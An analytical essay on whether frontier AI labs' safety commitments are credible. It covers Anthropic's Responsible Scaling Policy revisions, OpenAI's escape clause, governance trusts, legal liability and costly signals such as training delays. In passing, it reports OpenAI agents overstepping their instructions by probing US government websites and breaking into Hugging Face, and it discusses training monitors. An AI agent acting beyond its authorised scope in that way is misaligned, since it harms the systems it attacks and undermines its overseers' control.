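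The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to stay silent. He may even mean it, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose him if he talked, which would give the victim a reason to stay silent.

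Schelling made a similar point about a company's "right" to be sued. This right helps the company, because few people would lend it money or sign a contract with it if they couldn't take it to court.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) applies this reasoning to English history, arguing that the crown could borrow far more once it had less power over its lenders. The Stuart kings sometimes forced people to lend them money or failed to repay on time, and lenders could do little because the king could change the rules. After the revolution of 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of its loans. The government's debt then rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. Some later historians think the new institutions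 mattered less, because interest rates also rose and fell with wars.

North and Weingast noted that a ruler can earn trust by behaving well for a long time or by accepting rules he can't change. They thought the first rarely lasts, because sooner or later a ruler needs money more than a good reputation. A lab that is losing to a competitor could be in a similar position.

### How firmly different rules bind

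How strongly a rule binds a company depends on who judges whether it applies, who can change it, and what the company loses by breaking it. The forms below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who judges whether the rule applies | Who can change it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisable policy | Managers | Managers | Embarrassment |
| Board approval | The board, relying on managers' information | The board | Embarrassment and a dispute with directors |
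| Independent trust | Trustees, or directors they appoint | Often a large majority of shareholders | Managers may lose their jobs |
| Contract | The parties, then a court or arbitrator | The parties, if they all agree | Damages |
| Outside veto | The outside body | Whoever gave that body its power | The release cannot go ahead |
| Law | A regulator and the courts | The legislature | Fines, court orders or prosecution |

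Suppose the company in the invented release meeting has a rule against releasing a model while a test result remains unexplained. If managers can revise the rule, the head of product can ask them to change it before Tuesday. But if an outside body has to approve the release, he must persuade people who gain nothing from the customer's contract.

The order isn't strict. A lab and a cloud provider could agree to drop a safety clause from their contract if both would profit from a release, and a law with small fines may bind less than a contract with heavy damages. A law can also enforce a rule that the company is free to rewrite. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance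 Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic may therefore not face that fine for breaking a promise that appears only in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how a revisable rule can develop. The dates and most of the changes below come from Anthropic's changelog for the policy.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
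|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't build the required safeguards in time |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Made testing rules more flexible and widened the escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the threshold for automating AI research in two, and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its current security standard had to cover |
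| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removed the pause commitment and added risk reports and a roadmap of goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold, and that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
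| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold, and let Anthropic limit fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

The first version tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The commitment to pause had a narrow escape clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

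Version 2.0 made the exception much easier to use. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a disaster. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government.

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reported several ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. It concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility, and it extended the deadline to six months. Few companies would volunteer that they were three days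 late, and rushed tests may well be worse. Still, Anthropic responded to its shortfalls by loosening the rule as well as changing its conduct.

Version 2.2 is harder to interpret because it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first put that standard into effect. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risks the standard addressed. An outsider could accept that argument and still wonder whether Anthropic would have made it if the original standard had been easy to meet.

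Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the purpose of the policy by separating what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, for instance, moved to the industry recommendations. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. Now, they write, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

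Anthropic kept a small part of the pause in an appendix. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if every competitor near that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met, and the first promise ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

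The later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. Version 3.2 gave outsiders more influence, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public risk report. Version 3.4 also narrowed the AI research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research when progress would otherwise have fallen by half. The overall pace stays the same, so under version 3.4 the company hasn't reached the threshold, even though AI accounts for half of that progress. Readers can at least follow such changes, because Anthropic publishes marked-up versions, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revisions since the previous report near the beginning.

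### The dispute over dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it at length. He said a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies. He had wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, to test ideas that governments could later turn into law, and to help people agree on the risks.

Karnofsky objected to a unilateral pause mainly because competitors would carry on. He thought that some companies close behind Anthropic would see a pause as an opportunity. In the political climate of early 2026, he thought, it would also make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. The least careful developers would then set the pace. He did not rule out a future pause, but he doubted that anyone could write down in advance the conditions for a useful one.

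Karnofsky also shared Anthropic's concern that a company will be reluctant to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so triggers burdensome requirements. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't show that they could really help someone make a weapon. A strong incentive can easily determine how people interpret such ambiguous evidence.

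Critics replied that some people had supported Anthropic, or chosen to work there, because they believed its old promise to stop if its models became too dangerous to handle. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had compared the policy to tying the company to the mast, as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The official text encouraged that reading as late as May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The critics expected later versions to improve the safeguards, and few expected Anthropic to remove the promise to stop.

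Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change substantially, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He conceded that the first version had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large personal stake, but his argument about competitors doesn't depend on his honesty. His account of what people were entitled to believe deserves less weight. This is partly because Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the change than most critics, also concluded that Anthropic had let people think the commitment was binding and failed to correct them.

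Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, started out fairly negative and became more positive. They thought that once its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic could pause and lose ground, keep the commitment and use the escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option, because the second would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. But they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without copying the new risk reports. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic was at the time.

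Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market flotation to state that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in the system card for its newest model that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Under the old policy, a very similar finding would have triggered a requirement for security measures that Karnofsky considered unachievable without a pause. Under version 3.4, it mainly requires Anthropic to carry out planned security and monitoring work and submit its risk reports to outside review.

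If Karnofsky is right, a company will find it easier to admit reaching a threshold once the admission has milder consequences. But Anthropic's technology had also advanced since February, and leaving a known fact out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Critics can cite the same dates to support their own view, since Anthropic removed the pause less than nine months before it would probably have applied.

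### What a revisable rule can achieve

A company that can change its own rule will follow it only while following it does the company less harm than changing it would. Suppose weakening a safety policy would do a lab 50 units of harm through lost trust. The lab will build a required safeguard that does it 30 units of harm, even if it would rather not, but it will not accept a required pause that does 500, because amending the policy would do 450 less.

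Anthropic's record fits this pattern. The company built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and found that the cost was reasonable. Karnofsky thought it would not have become as resistant to misuse without the policy, because the work needed help from many teams that had other priorities. But Anthropic dropped the requirements that might have stopped it from competing. So a revisable policy can make a company somewhat more careful from day to day, but outsiders can't learn much from it about what the company will do when safety requires very large sacrifices.

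Frequent revision also makes it harder to rely on any single promise. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in a little under three years, or about once every four months. At that rate, a promise about what it will do in two years would go through about six revisions. If each revision had a 10% chance of removing the promise, the promise would have only a 53% chance of lasting. Most revisions were minor, so the real chance may be much higher for most promises, but outsiders can't know in advance which ones will be removed.

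The non-binding goals that came with version 3.0 have target dates, and Anthropic reports its own progress towards them. Meeting such a goal is some evidence of effort. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was more informative than most promises because it had a date and a standard of comparison. However, Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could achieve and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

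### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

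OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's second clause in one respect, because it requires a rival to have actually released a system, while Anthropic's required only that a rival be on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, so outsiders should find out if it uses the clause. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it may know little about them.

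If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can free all the others from their rules. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A rule that looks unconditional until a competitor does this would then lapse in about two years out of five. A company that weakens its safeguards under its clause might also give another company grounds to do the same.

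### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some companies give part of the decision to people who don't profit from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before its flotation, describes how votes are divided:

- The trust generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board. It has no vote on other shareholder matters and no claim on profits.
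- The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Employees other than the founders hold shares that let them vote only on certain limited matters.
- Public investors get one vote per share.

The trust can replace most of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. The trust has a smaller role in safety decisions. The board must consult it before changing the RSP but doesn't need its agreement. Unless a comparison with competitors plays a major part, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer don't need the trust's approval to decide that a risk assessment is good enough.

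Outsiders have seen the trust appoint directors, including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments show that the trust works as a legal body, but not whether the trustees would use the power that matters most for safety, which is to remove directors who had approved a dangerous release.

The trust's independence also depends on who can change it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, it protects outsiders against reckless managers only if the staff don't side with the managers. Employees may be more cautious than their leaders, and many joined because of the company's mission, but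 they also own shares that would lose value in a long pause. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain real control once enough founders have left, though he sees it as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody can tell from the filing whether it would. A trustee who had never intervened would have to intervene for the first time when founders, staff and shareholders had the most to lose.

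### The nonprofit that controls OpenAI

OpenAI's history shows what can happen when a body of this kind does intervene. A nonprofit has controlled the company from the start, and in November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had a clear legal right to do so. Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

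The dispute wasn't about a particular model, and people still disagree about whether the board was right. But it showed that the power to dismiss a chief executive is weak if his staff can leave with him. Anthropic's trustees know this too, and if they ever consider removing directors, they will have to ask how many researchers would leave with the founders.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer run the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the reorganisation it completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and on safety matters the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

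On paper, this gives the foundation more power over a release than Anthropic's trust has. But when the reorganisation took effect, nearly the same people sat on both OpenAI boards, so most of them were supervising themselves. The two attorneys general may be a more important constraint, because OpenAI agreed to the terms with them and can't replace them with friendlier officials if it wants to change those terms.

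### How the law makes statements costly

A company's public statements about safety can also bind it if someone can punish it for false ones. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A statement counts as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company didn't intend to.

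The FTC has long applied this rule to privacy policies. No general federal law required most websites to have such a policy, but a company that published one and broke it could face a case for deception. The first breach often costs little, because the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and can seek large fines only if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order.

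The FTC may turn to safety promises next. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena can require a company to hand over internal records that METR and other invited assessors see only with the company's consent, though it isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

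Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 added another source of liability. If a company's registration statement contains an important falsehood, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to show intent or recklessness.

Vague statements are legally much safer for a company than specific ones. In 2017 a US appeals court rejected a lawsuit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who said its code of ethics had misled them because the chief executive had been violating it. The judges considered the code aspirational. But a judge let shareholders proceed with a case against the coal company Massey Energy, which had told investors that safety came first and had published a low injury rate before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people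 in 2010. The case settled for $265 million.

Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors about anything that might plausibly go wrong. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". That is a remarkable warning for a company to give about its own technology, but its lawyers would have recommended a long list of risks however careful its managers were.

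Under both kinds of liability, a company can be punished for making false statements but not for changing its mind. A company that secretly ignores its pause commitment could be sued, but one that openly withdraws the commitment first has said nothing untrue, so Anthropic probably reduced its legal risk by publishing version 3.0 before the pause could apply. The law on deception therefore makes a lab's descriptions of its current safeguards more believable, but does little for the credibility of its plans. A lab is bound to follow its plans only if a legislature requires the conduct itself.

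Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and describes voluntary steps towards them, including a delay in training the company's next model. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A law that applied to every developer would answer Karnofsky's objection about competitors, at least within the countries that enforced it.

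### A firm rule may be wrong when it applies

People write binding rules before they know the situations they will apply to. Suppose a lab considers a rule requiring it to pause when its models reach a certain threshold. Suppose also that a pause would then have a 70% chance of reducing the risk to the public by 10 units, and a 30% chance of increasing it by 10 because a less careful competitor would take the lead.

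If the lab can't escape the rule, it pauses in every case, and the average reduction in risk is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4. If the lab keeps its freedom and is careful, it pauses only when pausing helps, and the average reduction is 7. If it keeps its freedom and is careless, it never pauses, and the reduction is 0.

The firm rule is therefore better for the public if the chance that the lab is careful is below 4/7, or about 57%. The lab's leaders, who are sure of their own good intentions, will sincerely prefer flexibility. An outsider who puts the chance at 40% should prefer the firm rule. Because outsiders can't observe the lab's safety culture, they and the leaders can agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about the rule. But if a pause were as likely to do harm as good, the firm rule would be worth nothing on average, and Karnofsky would be right even about a lab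 that nobody trusted.

A company can reduce this conflict by letting someone else decide when the time comes. An outside body with the power to block a release could consider the competitors, the test results and the current politics without having a financial stake in the company. It would need access to the lab's models and staff, and it could still make mistakes. Many governments have similarly handed decisions about interest rates to independent central banks, which can respond to events without having to win the next election.

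A notice period would be a smaller step. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic only has to publish a change on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may learn of a weaker rule on the day the company starts using it. Anthropic could promise to announce any weakening six months before it takes effect, except in an emergency that its trust agrees is real. The company could still correct a bad rule, but it could no longer weaken one to meet a launch date.

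## Actions that cost the company something

In 2026 AI labs delayed training runs, held back a finished model and lost government business, and each time people argued about whether the company had been careful or self-interested. Outsiders can ask four questions about any such act: what the company lost by it, whether anyone outside can confirm it, whether a careless company would have done it too, and what else could explain it. The third question tests whether the act is a believable signal, and the other three help to answer it.

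### Anthropic's training delay

In the essay of 30 November 2026 in which he proposed principles for legislation, Anthropic's chief executive also announced several restrictions on his own company:

- Anthropic put off the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
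- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

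He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, as 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If its next model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks later would cost the company roughly $750 million in revenue.

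Investors did not seem worried. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. They had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the company may have gained more from the announcement than it lost from the delay.

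The delay is also hard to confirm, because outsiders never saw the original training schedule. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is plausible, since many employees must know the schedule, and investors could sue over a false statement. Outside evaluators might also be able to check whether the pause is real. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was giving them a lasting place inside the company. A company with much to hide would want to avoid granting such access.

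Even a careless company might have delayed if it had a comfortable lead. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, who was sympathetic to Anthropic, noted that OpenAI had already had to slow down by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic stood to lose less ground to its main rival by delaying.

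Security is a second possible motive. Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect its model weights from theft, and a careless but shrewd company would also guard its most valuable property. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the other stated purpose, better alignment. Customers want models that behave well, but a company that cared only about sales would probably not have taken so many people off the teams that make its models more capable.

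### Costly to the company, small in effect

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so a six-week delay can set the company back by only a few days. Suppose a run would take 100 days with November's methods, and six more weeks of research cut that to 65 days. The run would then start 42 days late but finish only 7 days late.

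The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland's group estimates that keeping it up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a sustained 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the Lifland group's model, so the two results don't confirm each other. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

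Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. The analogy is a criticism of how little the slowdown achieves, and the driver could still be sincere.

Someone judging a lab's safety culture should look mainly at what the company expected to lose by an action, while someone judging whether the public is safe should look at the action's effect. If a lab cancels a launch worth $500 million over a flaw that turns out to be harmless, it has made nobody safer, but outsiders have learned a lot about how its managers decide. An engineer who spends an afternoon correcting a network setting may prevent a disaster, but her fix reveals little about the company's culture because a careless company would have let her make it too. Lawmakers who confuse evidence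 of good culture with evidence of public safety might rely on voluntary delays because the companies making them seem sincere.

In Anthropic's case, however, the estimate also affects the cost. If the delay sets the company's own research back by only a few days, the figure of $750 million is much too high, though the company could still lose more if its rivals use the six weeks well. How much the decision reveals about the company's culture depends on what Amodei and his colleagues believed when they made it. It is strong evidence if they thought they were giving up six weeks of a lead of a few months, and weaker evidence if they had done the same calculation as Lifland.

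The delay was also small relative to the company's speed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one he has adopted. Critics can fairly call that inconsistent, but Karnofsky's objection to unilateral pauses also applies to unilateral waits. The difference between the two waits may therefore show roughly how much of Anthropic's restraint depends on everyone else's.

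### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down earlier and more often:

- On 7 August it paused some work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.
- On 18 August it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold.
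- On 25 September it paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on US government websites, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
- On 28 September it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

The pauses probably hurt OpenAI. It was behind Anthropic in revenue, its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, and some investors were already disappointed. A company in that position has more reason to hurry than one with a lead. But Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so the company could put off much of the cost.

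The timing makes the pauses weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and even a careless company would have stopped work after such an attack to avoid a second one. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the company announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Sceptics quoted by 刘 suggested that labs might start using safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly.

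OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than the pauses, because the public can see that the model was not released and OpenAI named specific faults in it. But the company chose what to say about those faults, and it might have held back a model with the same faults simply to avoid annoying customers.

OpenAI also took on a continuing cost. It estimated that its expanded monitoring of training and testing uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work consumes. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨) reports that the company was also moving many researchers and much computing power to alignment and monitoring. A company that only wanted good publicity could announce a pause and quietly let the monitoring lapse. Given what happened to the Superalignment team's 20%, outsiders should want someone to check this 20%. They may get some evidence anyway, because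 the new system is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, whereas OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The Pentagon dispute

The clearest recent case of a lab losing something came from a dispute over how its models could be used, and had little to do with training. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

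On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. The label is meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued in March and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California soon blocked the measures while that case continued.

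This act does well on the first two questions. Hegseth had publicly threatened the penalty before the deadline, so Anthropic's leaders knew roughly what they were risking. Outsiders also did not have to take the company's word for the dispute, because a hostile government confirmed it and the parties argued about it in court.

A careless company would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, but companies that reached an agreement weren't necessarily careless. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours and said it had kept similar limits, though critics doubted that the deal's wording was as strong.

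Anthropic also had something to gain. Many of its staff might have objected if it had given in, and its app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart the next day. But it could hardly have counted on that to make up for billions in lost revenue.

The refusal is less clear evidence of how Anthropic would handle catastrophic risk. Its leaders were willing to accept a heavy loss over how a customer used their models, but three days earlier they had removed the company's commitment to pause. The same people can stand by a moral principle and still decide that they must keep training, so the refusal doesn't show whether the tester in the invented release meeting would get her two weeks.

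### The staff letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask their own employers to slow down, and they wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

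The letter put the companies at almost no disadvantage, because the measures it asked for would bind their rivals equally. Many signatures from one lab also don't show that the lab is careful. Staff might sign because their company encourages open discussion of risk, or because they have seen how the company works and want somebody to restrain it.

The letter does show that many people who know the technology well think they may need a way to slow it down and don't expect their employers to manage that alone.

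### Positions on bills and political money

Companies also show what they want when they try to influence laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and had asked the governor to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both companies expressed support and called for a national standard.

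The money shows a sharper difference:

| Donor | Gift | What the recipient wants |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future | One light national framework in place of separate state laws |
| Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |
| Meta | Tens of millions of dollars to its own political groups | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |

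In November 2025, Leading the Future, a group that OpenAI's president had funded, chose its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. A month later, OpenAI publicly welcomed the act while the group was campaigning against Bores. Someone who read only OpenAI's statements would not have known about the campaign.

These sums are too small to be serious sacrifices. At its July 2026 rate, Anthropic took in $20 million in less than three hours. Political donations are informative because of whom they support. A careless company could afford the same donation but would not want to help elect people who would regulate it strictly.

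Another advantage of official records over press releases is that companies must file them. Federal lobbying reports appear every quarter and list what a company spent, which issues and bills it lobbied on, and which parts of government it contacted. Knowingly filing a false report can lead to a fine or prison. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, must name their donors.

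The records still leave a lot out. A lobbying report shows that a company worked on a bill, but not whether it wanted the bill passed, weakened or defeated. Companies can also let a trade association argue for unpopular positions, or give to nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors. Public First Action is one such group, and people know about Anthropic's gift to it because Anthropic announced the gift.

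It can also be unclear whose views a donation represents. Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI can truthfully say it did not fund Leading the Future. The couple also gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump, so he may have cared about good relations with the administration as much as about any state law. But he helps run OpenAI, so his donations are relevant to outsiders who want to know what its leaders would do under pressure.

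Even support for regulation can be selfish, since rules can burden smaller competitors more than a rich company. This explanation doesn't fit SB 53 well, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A better objection is that Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one changed little for it. Amodei's new proposals would restrict the company much more, including by giving the government power to block a training run. If future filings show Anthropic spending heavily to get them passed, that would be stronger evidence than its support for SB 53.

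### How the acts compare

| Act | Cost to the company | Can outsiders confirm it? | Would a careless company do it? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps far less | Only through insiders or evaluators | Less likely, but possible with a lead | Protecting its weights; reassuring investors |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Small so far | Only through insiders or evaluators | Possibly | Promoting the law it wants |
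| OpenAI's training pauses | Lost time while behind a rival | Partly | Quite likely after such incidents | Political pressure; disappointing runs |
| OpenAI holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed sales | Yes, though not the reasons | Less likely | Fear of annoying customers; the White House meeting |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | A large contract, with billions at risk | Yes | Unlikely | Loyalty of staff and customers |
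| The staff letter | Almost nothing | Yes | Its staff might | Worry about their own employer |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | Trivial | Yes | Unlikely | Influence over the rules it will face |

### Could a company fake a whole record?

A sceptic can explain every row of the table without assuming that the company cares about safety. Amodei writes that when new recruits joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He sees this as a way to improve the whole industry, but it also means that a reputation for safety attracts scarce talent, which a careless company would want too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise such practices just to seem like a good fit.

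Defenders can reply that a company is unlikely to keep acting against its interests for show. Suppose a careful company chooses safety over its own interests in 80% of the cases where they conflict, and a careless one does so in 40%. One such choice is twice as likely from the careful company, and five in a row are 2⁵, or 32, times as likely.

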